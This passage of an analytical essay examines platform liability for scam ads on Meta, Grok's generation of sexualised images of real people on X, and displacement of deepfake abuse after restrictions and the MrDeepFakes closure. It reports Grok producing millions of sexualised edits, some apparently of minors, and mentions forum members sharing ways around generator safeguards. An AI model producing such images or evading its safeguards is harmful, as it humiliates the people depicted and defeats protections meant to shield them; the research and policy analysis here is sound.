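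Below the threshold, Meta used what it called penalty bids. Suppose a shop bids 10 cents to show someone an ad and a suspected fraudster bids 14. If Meta halves the suspect's bid, the shop wins, and the suspect must offer more than 20 cents to beat it. Some fraudsters will drop out, while those who make enough from their victims will stay and pay more. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said that tests after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue, so the penalty probably deterred some fraudsters. But it also raised Meta's revenue from each scam ad that still ran, so in Spier and Van Loo's terms, Meta would have to face larger damages for removal to be worthwhile.

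According to a February document, Meta also barred the team vetting suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost the company more than 0.15 per cent of its revenue, about $135 million, in the first half of 2025. Meta was earning around $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads with the highest legal risk. Even if the team had never blocked an honest advertiser by mistake, it could have removed only about 4 per cent of that money. Stone said the 0.15 per cent figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

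He called the documents "a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". The 10 per cent estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive", he said, because it counted many legitimate ads, but he gave no corrected number. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025. The fall in reports is encouraging, but people also stop reporting when nothing happens. In 2023 Meta's staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent of valid reports about scam messages.

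### Ability or incentive

Meta's campaign against fraud from China is the best test of what the company could do about scam ads. In 2024 Chinese companies bought over $18 billion of its ads, and staff calculated that about 19 per cent of that money came from scams and other banned content. A dedicated team cut the share to 9 per cent in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team and began accepting new Chinese agencies again, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16 per cent. Reuters linked the change in policy to input from Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere.

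Meta could also have verified every advertiser's identity. Staff thought they could introduce verification in any country within six weeks. They estimated it would cost about $2 billion to run worldwide and could reduce Meta's revenue by up to 4.8 per cent, or nearly $8 billion at the 2024 level. Google, which began verifying all its advertisers in 2020, says it has covered more than 90 per cent of them. Meta says 70 per cent of its revenue now comes from verified advertisers. In an April 2025 review of forums where fraudsters discuss their trade, Meta's staff concluded that scams were easier to advertise on Meta than on Google.

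Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion, but according to a November 2024 document, the income it made every six months from its riskiest scam ads almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. It planned to reduce the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods gradually, from 10.1 per cent in 2024 to 5.8 per cent in 2027.

Some of the problem is hard to solve, and Stone is right that verification is "not a silver bullet". Fraudsters use AI to forge identity documents, banned advertisers return under new names, and even large advertisers can list false addresses. Reuters found that the address listed for the headquarters of Beijing Tengze, one of Meta's 200 largest advertisers, did not exist.

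Other failures resulted from Meta's choices. A small advertiser could collect eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, and some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, its staff found that only 23 per cent broke the company's own rules.

Facebook users told a federal appeals court in July 2026 that Meta "has the capacity to combat deceptive Facebook ads", according to MediaPost's *Facebook Users To Court* (2026). Meta argues that its terms of service do not promise "the impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). Perfect screening is impossible, but halving the Chinese share within six months was evidently possible, so Meta's incentives seem to be the main obstacle to a large reduction.

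### What changed when the law required verification

In 2023 Taiwan ordered platforms to verify anyone advertising financial products. Meta asked for more time and then did too little to satisfy the regulators, who in 2024 extended the duty to all advertisers and threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff had found that about 18 per cent of its Taiwanese advertising, worth $342 million a year, broke the company's rules. Fines on 1,900 ads would have equalled that sum. Staff concluded that leaving Taiwan would be cheaper than disobeying, and Meta hurried to comply. Taiwan fined it about $590,000 for four violations in 2025, so the threat of fines changed Meta's behaviour far more than the fines themselves did.

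Singapore also requires verification, and has ordered some use of facial recognition against the impersonation of public figures. Reuters gives these figures for the effect of enforcement:

| Measure | Source of the figure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Investment scam ads in Taiwan | Taiwan's digital ministry | down 96% |
| Ads impersonating someone in Taiwan | Taiwan's digital ministry | down 94% |
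| Scam ads in Taiwan and Singapore, straight after verification | Meta's tests | down by up to 29% |
| Banned ads as a share of Meta's revenue from China, second half of 2024 | Meta's documents | 19% to 9% |

The ministry's figures come closest to measuring scam ads that use faked celebrities, but they can't be credited to verification alone, because Taiwan also built an AI system to scan ads on Meta's platform and opened a portal for public reports. Meta's figure of 29 per cent, which is far smaller, better isolates the immediate effect of verification.

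Neither source shows a worldwide gain. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser's ads in Taiwan, its system spent his budget on showing them more often in the other countries he had chosen. Staff wrote that the revenue was "redistributed/rerouted" and that the harm would move too. Because this displacement happens within one company, Meta could stop it by refusing the advertiser everywhere.

Regulators who measure progress by searching for scam ads can also get misleadingly good results. To avoid mandatory verification in Japan, Meta's staff worked out which words officials typed into its public Ad Library, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. They wrote of making such ads "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists, and later used the method in other countries. Stone said the deleted ads were removed from the platform as well as the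 library. This stopped those ads from doing more harm, but the searches no longer gave a fair sample of what users saw.

### Shifting the loss

Unlike verification rules, reimbursement rules move the loss from the victim to a company. Since October 2024, Britain has required banks to repay most people tricked into making domestic transfers, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. Banks now have a strong reason to question suspicious payments, but platforms pay nothing under the scheme. A British regulator had found that Meta's products were involved in 54 per cent of payment scam losses in 2023.

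Platforms face more legal exposure in the EU and Australia. In November 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed that a platform that fails to remove fraudulent content after learning of it must compensate the bank that repaid the victim. The platform would be liable only after a report, so it could owe nothing for an ad that takes people's savings on its first day. A 2025 Australian law allows the government to impose scam-prevention duties on banks, phone companies and digital platforms, with fines that can exceed A$50 million.

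Meta's staff estimated that liability for users' losses in Europe and Britain could cost as much as $9.3 billion, more than the $7 billion a year the company earned worldwide from its highest-risk scam ads. If that estimate is roughly right, this kind of liability would cost Meta more than the ads earn, whereas fines would cost it less.

### American lawsuits

American victims have had little success against Meta so far. A federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action over investment ads that Meta's AI tools had allegedly enabled, because federal securities law barred the state claims (Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*). In a suit by two financial professionals whom scammers had impersonated, a judge called Meta's arguments for dismissal "very compelling" (Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*). Three more users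 sued over crypto ads in September 2026 (MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams*, 2026).

Governments have also begun suing Meta. The US Virgin Islands sued in December 2025 and Santa Clara County, California, in May 2026, and Rhode Island became the first state to sue on 22 October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* that, according to the complaint, one set of ads impersonated a senior Bank of America executive to draw people into stock scams on WhatsApp, and an ad promising to reverse Alzheimer's disease ran in more than 2,000 versions. The state wants penalties, refunds, a court-appointed monitor and Meta's profits from the ads. Taking the profits would remove Meta's financial incentive to carry scam ads, regardless of how much the victims lost.

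Rhode Island also alleges that Meta helped create some of the ads. If a court treats text or pictures from Advantage+ as Meta's own, Section 230 may not cover them.

### The FTC and ad optimisation

In September 2026 the FTC asked the public whether it should update its rule on the impersonation of governments and businesses, or take other action, to address how platforms optimise scam ads. Platforms optimise an ad by testing versions of it and finding the people most likely to respond. According to MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026), the agency wrote that platforms "profit from optimizing online ads for third parties" whether or not those parties are legitimate. Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads* quotes the agency as saying that tech companies "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk", which is close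 to Spier and Van Loo's argument. The announcement proposed no specific wording.

In 2024 the FTC proposed extending its rule on impersonating governments and businesses to cover people who impersonate individuals, and suppliers who know or have reason to know that a scheme will use their goods or services. The existing rule does not seem to cover a fake of an actor who represents no company, so a new duty on optimisation could miss many celebrity scams unless the FTC also adds individuals.

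The "reason to know" test would fit penalty bids well, since a platform that charges an advertiser more because it considers them a likely fraudster can hardly deny having reason to suspect them. But the test could also discourage platforms from estimating the risk at all, much as the Prodigy ruling penalised a service for screening. A duty to verify would avoid this problem because it applies whatever the platform suspects. In a comment filed on 30 November, the privacy group EPIC asked the FTC to make platforms verify who buys optimisation, refuse to sell it to confirmed impersonators and keep records of the ads they sell. EPIC cited FTC data showing that Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impersonation scams in 2025.

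### Messages and calls

Fraudsters who couldn't advertise would still have other ways to reach people. In December 2024 Meta's staff estimated that its users faced 22 billion "organic" (unpaid) scam attempts a day, such as fake dating profiles, on top of the 15 billion scam ads.

One such scam began when a hacker took over the Facebook account of a recruiter for the Royal Canadian Air Force and used it to promote a crypto investment to her friends. The recruiter estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports before it took the account offline. By then a former army colleague had lost C$40,000, and at least four other military colleagues had also lost money. Because the hacker bought no ads, Meta could not have stopped the scam by verifying advertisers or refusing payment.

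Taiwan's figures count only ads, so they don't show whether fraudsters there turned to private messages or phone calls. Some probably did, but they would have lost the ad targeting that finds likely victims among millions of strangers. A fraudster who sends messages has to find those people himself, although chatbots and cloned voices make each conversation less work. Advertiser verification doesn't affect fraud by message or phone, but Britain's reimbursement rule still applies, because the victim has to send the money through a bank however the fraudster reached her.

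## Grok on X: when the host also runs the generator

Rhode Island will have to prove that Meta helped create some of the scam ads it carried. There is no such doubt with Grok, because the platform's own software made the pictures and posted them. Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's company, which also owns X. It has been part of X since December 2024, and users can now tag its account in a public reply and get an answer in the same thread. In December 2025 xAI also let them edit photos with it.

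Until then, the man in the earlier example had to find a tool, upload his colleague's photo, generate the fake in private and post it somewhere. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes how Grok on X reduces these steps to one. He types an instruction under a photo she has posted, and the altered picture appears below, where her followers can see it.

### The surge and the two restrictions

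In late December, users increasingly asked Grok to undress people in photos. Use of the feature rose sharply after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), reports that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about fourteen times as many.

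By 3 January, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) had quoted a post from Grok's account about "lapses in safeguards" that "we" were "urgently fixing". A chatbot's post is poor evidence of what its makers were doing, and the sexualized images kept appearing for days. On 6 January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

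On 8 January, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users. On 14 January, it said that nobody could now prompt the account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Neither restriction covered Grok's separate app and website. X also blocked some prompts only in certain countries. Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* criticises this because someone in a country where the prompts are allowed can still make a fake of a woman in a country where they are blocked.

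### How many images, and of what

Three groups estimated what the pictures showed. AI Forensics, a non-profit, published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) on 5 January. The *Times* and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning non-profit, followed on 22 January.

| Who counted | What they examined | How they classified it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
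| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 images | A Google vision model judged age | 53% showed people in minimal attire; 2% showed someone who looked 18 or under |
| *New York Times* | 525,000 images from 1–7 January | One AI model found women, another found sexual images, and reporters checked a selection | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| CCDH | A random sample of 20,000 from late December to early January | AI-assisted | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |

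The *Times* and CCDH estimates differ mostly because of their definitions. The *Times* counted only women and chose a conservative figure, while CCDH included men and children and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over earlier research on X. A court dismissed the case, and his appeal was pending in January. I see no sign that the dispute distorted CCDH's count, since AI Forensics found that more than half of images fell into a narrower category.

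CCDH's best-known figure is its estimate that Grok made 23,000 sexualised images of children. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the group extrapolated from a sample to all the images Grok had made. The sample contained 101 such images, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

None of these counts measured consent. According to SpaceDaily, CCDH did not say how many of the images were made without it. Some users were editing photos of themselves, and others were mocking politicians. The totals are therefore good evidence of how much sexual imagery the feature produced, but only an upper limit on the number of victims.

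Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still up on 15 January, about a week after the sampling period ended. X could not claim, as other hosts could, that it had not found the images or could not tell that a model had made them, because its parent company's model had made every one and a single account had posted them. It could have hidden all of that account's images while it sorted them.

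### What happened to output after each restriction

Conger and colleagues report that the first restriction significantly reduced the number of images, but they give no figure for the days after it. After the second restriction, Grok mostly stopped producing bikini pictures on request but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

The only large measurement from later in the year comes from Fontana and colleagues, who used ten accounts to collect a roughly random sample of about 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of them, and the images could still be retrieved in 50,041. An open AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and received one. A team member checked every flag and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 per cent of the conversations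 with retrievable images. The rate falls to 2.94 per cent without the 57 in which users presented themselves as the person shown.

Three per cent is far below January's 41 to 65 per cent, but the figures measure different things. The January counts included every sexualised picture, whatever the user had asked for. Fontana and colleagues counted a case only if the request was explicit and Grok complied. They have no data from before the restrictions and decline to say whether abuse rose or fell.

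They are right to be cautious about the size of the change but, I think, too cautious about its direction. Even if all 1,436 conversations with missing pictures had been abusive, the rate would still be under 6 per cent. For January's rate to have been that low, more than four in five of the images the *Times* counted would have to fall outside the stricter definition. The total number of images had also dropped once free users lost access. Abuse very probably fell a long way, though nobody has measured by how much.

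Confirmed cases continued throughout the five weeks, and on one day they exceeded 6 per cent of image conversations. They came from 839 users, and the nine most active accounted for 20.3 per cent of the cases. Only subscribers could use the feature by then, so X presumably had payment details for all nine. Closing those accounts would have removed about a fifth of the cases without any change to the model.

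### Who made the picture, in law

Hosting laws assume that users make content and platforms store it. When the platform itself generates the content, removing it on request doesn't stop the model from generating more. Just Security argues that regulators should instead control what the model can produce.

In American law the question is whether Section 230 covers the picture at all. The immunity extends only to information "provided by another information content provider", and anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information counts as a provider of it. Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After ‘@Grok Is This True?’*, examines the problem for the answers Grok gives when users ask whether a war video is genuine. He compares three appeals court cases:

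- In *Dyroff*, a site kept its immunity because users had written the posts and its recommendation features were neutral tools.
- In *Roommates.com*, a flat-sharing site lost immunity for a form that made users answer discriminatory questions, but kept it for a blank comment box.
- In *Henderson*, a company that compiled public records could be sued because its own processing had allegedly introduced the errors.

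X's best argument is that Grok resembles the blank box, since the user chooses the photo and writes the instruction. That argument is weaker for image generation than for most tools, because the user supplies only a photo of a clothed woman and a few words, and the model generates the body. *Henderson* is the closer match, because the harmful part of the result comes from the company's processing. X might also argue that xAI is "another" provider, since the two are separate legal entities, but that would leave xAI without immunity for its own output. Villanueva found no court that had set a clear rule for a platform's built-in AI.

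If courts agree that Grok's pictures are the company's own content, states could regulate them more freely. Section 230 blocked California's election-deepfake law because the law held platforms responsible for other people's videos. That objection would not apply to a law that held a company responsible for what its own generator produces.

The Digital Services Act makes the same assumption in its rules on hosts' liability, but it also gives regulators a route that avoids the question of authorship. Articles 34 and 35 require the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks arising from the design of their services and related systems. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) read X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok and that one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She concludes from the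 corporate and technical links between X and Grok that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed it. Otherwise a platform could escape the duty by choosing which of its features to assess.

How Britain's Online Safety Act applies to a Grok picture depends on where the picture appears. On X, Grok's pictures appear among users' posts, so X's duties on illegal content cover them. Those duties generally do not apply when a user requests the same picture in the standalone Grok app, because the exchange is only between the user and the chatbot. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone service. It could at most enforce age checks if the service produced pornography. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened its own investigation into both X and xAI,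 including how they developed Grok. Since 6 February, users in Britain have also committed an offence merely by asking for such a picture.

### Pictures that may be too clothed for the law

When the surge came, the Take It Down Act's ban on publishing fake intimate images already applied, but its requirement that platforms remove them would not take effect for another four months. Neither would have covered many of the pictures, because the Act applies only to images that show sexually explicit conduct, sexual fluids, or uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipples. A bikini picture falls outside it, even if the woman finds it humiliating.

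Fontana and colleagues sorted their confirmed cases by type of request, and most fell into more than one type. Users asked for more revealing clothing in 60.4 per cent of cases, a sexualised outfit in 54.1 per cent, and clothes removed or more skin exposed in 42.2 per cent. The last type is the most likely to meet the Act's test, but it includes requests only to unbutton a shirt, so probably more than half of the pictures fell outside the Act. The people shown in those pictures could still complain under X's own rules, but complaints made that way led to no removals in the Michigan audit.

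About four-fifths of the people shown appeared to be women. The team's software classed 22.7 per cent as private individuals, but it identified people's public roles correctly only 52 per cent of the time, so that share is very rough.

A stricter definition of harm is possible but hard to write. A rule against any edit that sexualises a real person would cover the bikini pictures, but also much fashion advertising and satire. The EU's new ban, which began to apply on 2 December 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*, also depends on exposure. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes in its summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, that an edit does not count as manipulation if it leaves intimate parts no more exposed than before. Swapping a dress for an equally opaque costume would therefore seem lawful.

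The ban also goes further than any takedown law. Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) reports that the ban covers systems made to produce such images and also forbids putting an AI system on the market without reasonable safety measures against them. That duty falls on the developer, whether or not anyone posts the result. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed the ban, because it had not yet enforced its existing rules against X.

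### Eleven months of investigations

Neither of the two main European cases had produced a decision by early December 2026. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, three days before the first restriction, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January, two days before the second. The timing suggests that regulatory pressure helped, though X also faced public anger and bans on Grok in several countries. In February and March Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok from their own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

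In October, Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It had discovered that accounts with no proof of age could sometimes reach pornography on X, a fault unrelated to Grok, which X fixed at once. Ofcom had made no findings on Grok and promised another update before the end of the year.

The European Commission opened its Grok case on 26 January, and Vergnolle described it as still undecided on 3 December. The Commission has fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, but for earlier breaches such as misleading blue checkmarks. That investigation took two years, and at the same pace the Commission would rule on Grok in early 2028. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September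 to support X.

California opened an inquiry in January, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* Minnesota has since banned nudification tools, and xAI is challenging the ban in court. Private plaintiffs are also suing xAI. Vergnolle cites one complaint alleging that the company failed to build "industry-standard guardrails", and a separate accusation that it trained its model on child abuse material. According to internal documents she cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while the service was growing toward an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

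The writer Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York in January over sexual images Grok made of her. xAI then sued her in federal court in Texas, arguing that its user agreement required her to bring her claims there. A woman who sues over such images can therefore be sued herself because she accepted the service's terms.

While these cases went on, the company changed what Grok would do in only days. That speed is the main evidence for putting duties on developers. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can reduce the output of every user at once, including those whose victims never find out. The Grok case shows less about models that people download, because the developer can't change those copies later.

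### What the Stable Diffusion versions show

For downloadable models, the developer's decisions matter most before release. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) examined how those decisions affect later misuse. They listed ten families of open video models, each with more than 10,000 downloads in a month. They counted how often each family appeared in searches of six Reddit forums (three sexual, three not), Civitai (the best-known site for sharing customised models) and an archive of Civitai.

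A model's general popularity did not explain how much people used it for sexual material. Alibaba's Wan had 16 per cent of the hits on the ordinary Reddit forums and 40 per cent on the sexual ones. Mochi 1 had 13.6 per cent of the ordinary model listings on Civitai and the archive but only 0.7 per cent of the sexual ones. The safeguards behind these differences are mostly unknown. Alibaba's technical report has only one sentence on filtering sexual material out of the training data, and only one of the ten developers answered the team's questions.

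Stable Diffusion is a better test because its developer, Stability AI, changed the image model's training data between versions. The first versions were trained on web images that included pornography, but the company filtered out adult content for version 2, released in November 2022. It did not say what it did for the next large version, SDXL. Users customise each version and share the results, which Civitai tags as sexual or not. The last column below is derived from the two before it.

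| Version | Models tagged sexual | Sexual models per ordinary model | Ordinary models, implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x (2022) | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 76,000 |
| 2.x (filtered) | 186 | 0.20 | about 900 |
| SDXL (2023) | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 28,000 |

The drop from 37,075 to 186 overstates the effect of filtering, because people abandoned version 2 for nearly all uses and the number of ordinary models fell almost as steeply. The ratio of the two is a fairer measure, and it fell by about 60 per cent before rising above its old level with SDXL.

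Filtering also helps explain the abandonment. Reddit users complained that version 2 was useless for sexual content, though they also found it poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles. So the filter probably worked and drove users away, which gives a developer a reason to drop it. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the model's design or users' tastes may also have contributed. Their counts cover all sexual material, which they use as a proxy for non-consensual material.

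The comparison supports the limited claim that a developer's choices affect how much people use its own model for abuse. It provides little evidence about total abuse, because anyone who disliked version 2 could keep using version 1.

### Whether restricting one service sends users to others

Kamachee and colleagues argue that small obstacles reduce harm even when tools without safeguards already exist. The usual objection to controls on developers, which they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, is that restricting one company only moves its users to those tools. In reply, they cite research on piracy in which removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent, although pirated copies remained available. They expect obstacles to work particularly well against intimate fakes because many of the people who make them are teenagers with little technical skill.

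Piracy is an imperfect parallel, since a film has a legal version to buy and a fake nude does not. The surge on X is more direct evidence. Output rose fourteenfold in nine days, even though nudify apps and open models had been available for years before December 2025. One more tool would have changed little if the people who wanted such pictures had already been using the existing ones. Many of the users had evidently not looked for an app, but would undress a stranger in a picture when it took one sentence and their friends were doing it. Most of them probably did not look for an app afterwards either.

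No study has counted where Grok's users went. The closest data come from *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026), which collected 24,105 items over 41 days from a board on the forum 4chan where people ask others to make fake nudes. Open models produced most of the pictures, and non-celebrities were the main targets, so a determined user does have an alternative to Grok. But only 22.6 per cent of requests received a response. A user who moved there from Grok would have gone from getting instant results to making requests that would probably go unanswered, unless he learned to run a model himself. The study did not compare the board before and after January, so it can't show whether Grok's restrictions sent anyone there.

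Displacement can also happen on X itself. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X*, a piece for the research group AlgorithmWatch, that the problem of AI-generated sexual images on X goes well beyond Grok and that X blocked the group's research into it. In late 2025, X also rejected a Digital Services Act data request from Fontana and colleagues, which is one reason they have no figures from before the restrictions.

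Grok users who were restricted on X would most likely have turned to Grok's own app and website. Conger and colleagues found that in late January both were still making sexual images in private, and anyone could save one and post it by hand. Meta caused similar displacement when its system moved blocked Taiwanese ads to other countries, and Grok's owner could prevent it in the same way, by applying one rule everywhere. That would also protect women from images that are never posted publicly and so can't be found and reported for takedown.

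## The closure of MrDeepFakes and where its users went

In May 2025 MrDeepFakes, the best-known website for sexual deepfakes, shut down for good, a week after the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act. This was a more drastic step than X's restrictions on Grok, and two researchers have tried to measure what followed. If closing a host contains the harm, the number of these fakes posted on the remaining sites should not have risen afterward.

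### A site that began with a ban

MrDeepFakes began as a replacement for r/deepfakes, the forum where the hobby had started. It opened in 2018, a week after Reddit banned the forum. The site had little activity in its first few years and grew quickly only from 2021, when interest in sexual deepfakes rose across the internet.

*Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) draws on the site's public pages, collected in October and November 2023. The site then held 42,986 videos from 1,880 uploaders, and they had been viewed more than 1.5 billion times. Its rules allowed deepfakes only of celebrities, using thresholds such as 100,000 Instagram followers. Of the 1,942 people who appeared most often, 271 (14 per cent) fell far short of the thresholds, and 29 had no online presence. Two uploaders had posted over 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newsreaders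 who had few or no followers.

Visitors could also commission a fake. Han and colleagues found 830 paid requests and 58 posts that named a price, which averaged $87.50 and ranged from $1 to $1,500. Regulars told buyers to be wary of anything under $50. A video cost more if few pictures of the woman's face were available or the buyer wanted it quickly. More than half of the forum's threads were about tools for making the videos, and members shared ways to get around the protections that developers had built into those tools.

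On 5 May 2025, visitors to MrDeepFakes found only a notice citing data loss and a message that "a critical service provider has terminated service permanently" (reproduced in NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down*, 2025). According to 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*, nobody outside the site knew which provider had withdrawn or why. The House had voted on the Act on 28 April, so the provider may have been reacting to it, but no one has confirmed this.

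### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, treated the vote and the closure as a single event because the two came too close together to separate. They counted weekly posts on three other sites from November 2024 through September 2025, including 23 weeks after the vote. They also counted newly active contributors, people who had not posted there in the previous two months.

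The researchers withheld the names of two of the three sites to avoid sending them visitors. Website A is a large forum with a section for fakes of people who meet the site's standard for fame. Website B is an image-sharing site where users sort their own posts into categories. On the third site, 4chan, the researchers read the opening posts of 1,000 randomly chosen threads from a board for "adult requests", and 86.1 per cent asked for a synthetic sexual image of someone. Most of the targets seemed to be private people, often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

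Comparing posts before and after the event would mislead, because a growing site gets more posts regardless of what Congress does. The researchers used a synthetic control, which predicts how one section of a site would have developed without the event by taking a weighted average of other sections of the same site. Suppose the deepfake section gets 500 posts a week before the event, and two sections for ordinary pornography get 400 and 800. Weighting the smaller ordinary section at three quarters and the larger at one quarter gives 500. The software chooses the weights that best match the deepfake section's numbers over all the weeks before the event, then keeps them fixed. If the ordinary sections later get 440 and 880 posts, the weighted average predicts 550. If the deepfake section gets 900, the excess that week is 350.

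| Site and section | What they counted | Average weekly difference from the prediction | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.100 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 0.018 |
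| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 0.167 |

The excess was about a third of the 4chan board's average weekly traffic, about half of Website A's and about a ninth of Website B's AI category.

To calculate p-values, the researchers repeated the analysis for each ordinary section as if the event had targeted it, then ranked all the sections by how sharply each had departed from its own prediction. The deepfake section on Website A came first of 27, and the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 27, or 0.037. On 4chan only ten boards were usable, including the request board, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.1. That result could not have met the usual standard of 0.05 however large the effect was, although Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro still mark it as significant. Coming first on three separate sites is unlikely to be luck, but it is harder to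 establish what caused the rise.

### Other explanations for the rise

On Website A, posting began to exceed the predicted level in mid-March, about seven weeks before MrDeepFakes closed, so users leaving the closed site can't have started the rise. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the American law, or reacted to Britain's Online Safety Act, which required sites to assess their risks by 16 March. When they moved the event's start back to that date, the average excess barely changed, at 763 posts a week, but the measure of how sharply the section had departed from the prediction rose eightfold, which points to a cause in March. Anticipation of the American law is a weak explanation for Website A, because its operators do not seem to honour any removal requests and its users had little reason to worry about a takedown law.

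4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April and came back three days before the House vote. The request board and its comparison boards were still recovering in the first weeks after the event, and some may have recovered faster than others. Uneven recovery could account for a gap in May, but it is a poor explanation for an average excess of more than 3,000 posts a week over five months.

A more serious problem, affecting all three sites, is that the comparison sections contain ordinary pornography. They share a site's general ups and downs but don't benefit when image generators get better or cheaper, as they did throughout 2025. Anything that boosted only AI material in those months would look like an effect of the vote and the closure.

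Website B is the weakest of the three cases. Its AI-generated category can include pictures of women who don't exist, which don't harm anyone in the way a fake of a real woman does. Posts in the celebrity category also fell, by nearly two thirds as much as posts in the AI category rose. That fall was not statistically significant, but the researchers acknowledge that some users may have relabelled the same kind of picture.

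The increase also seems too large for migration alone to explain. It was about 4,100 posts a week across the three sites, most of them on 4chan. MrDeepFakes gained an average of about 290 videos and forum posts a week between its founding and late 2023. Even if that pace had risen fivefold by 2025, its contributors would have supplied only about a third of the increase. Some of the rest may have come from people who had only watched videos there and now had to ask for them elsewhere. The study's data can't confirm this or rule it out, because they count posts on the three sites and don't track users from MrDeepFakes.

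More posts do not necessarily mean that more people saw fakes, either. The typical video on MrDeepFakes had drawn about 14,300 views by late 2023, while 4chan posts disappear within days. Many of the additional 4chan posts were requests or replies rather than pictures, and most requests on a similar 4chan board went unanswered. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro argue that their counts understate total engagement, but they did not subtract the audience that MrDeepFakes lost. The closure may have reduced the number of people who saw fakes of celebrities even while posting rose, but that would not help a classmate whose picture someone sends to a request board.

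There is good evidence that the closure of the leading site and a strong legal signal did not reduce posting on these three sites. The evidence that the closure caused the rise in posting is weaker, though users moving from the closed site probably explain some of the rise.

The study provides no evidence on enforced takedown, because its data end almost eight months before May 2026, when the Act first required platforms to remove anything. The ban on publishing such images was in force for most of the period, but prosecutors had not yet won a conviction under it. The three sites would probably respond very differently to the removal duty. Website B lists more than 700 sites, models and publishers whose material it has agreed not to host, and seems to comply with removal requests. 4chan explains how to send a request, but a post there may disappear on its own before anyone acts on the request.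 Website A appears to run on infrastructure in Belize and offers no way to request removal.

### What followed earlier bans

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro describe mixed evidence from bans on Reddit and Twitter. Some studies found less activity and less abuse on the platform that imposed the ban, while others found that users moved and stayed active in less visible places. Both can be true, because a platform can become cleaner while the people it expelled carry on elsewhere. Studies of extremist forums, dark-web drug markets and criminal services for hire have also found that activity resumed after a shutdown.

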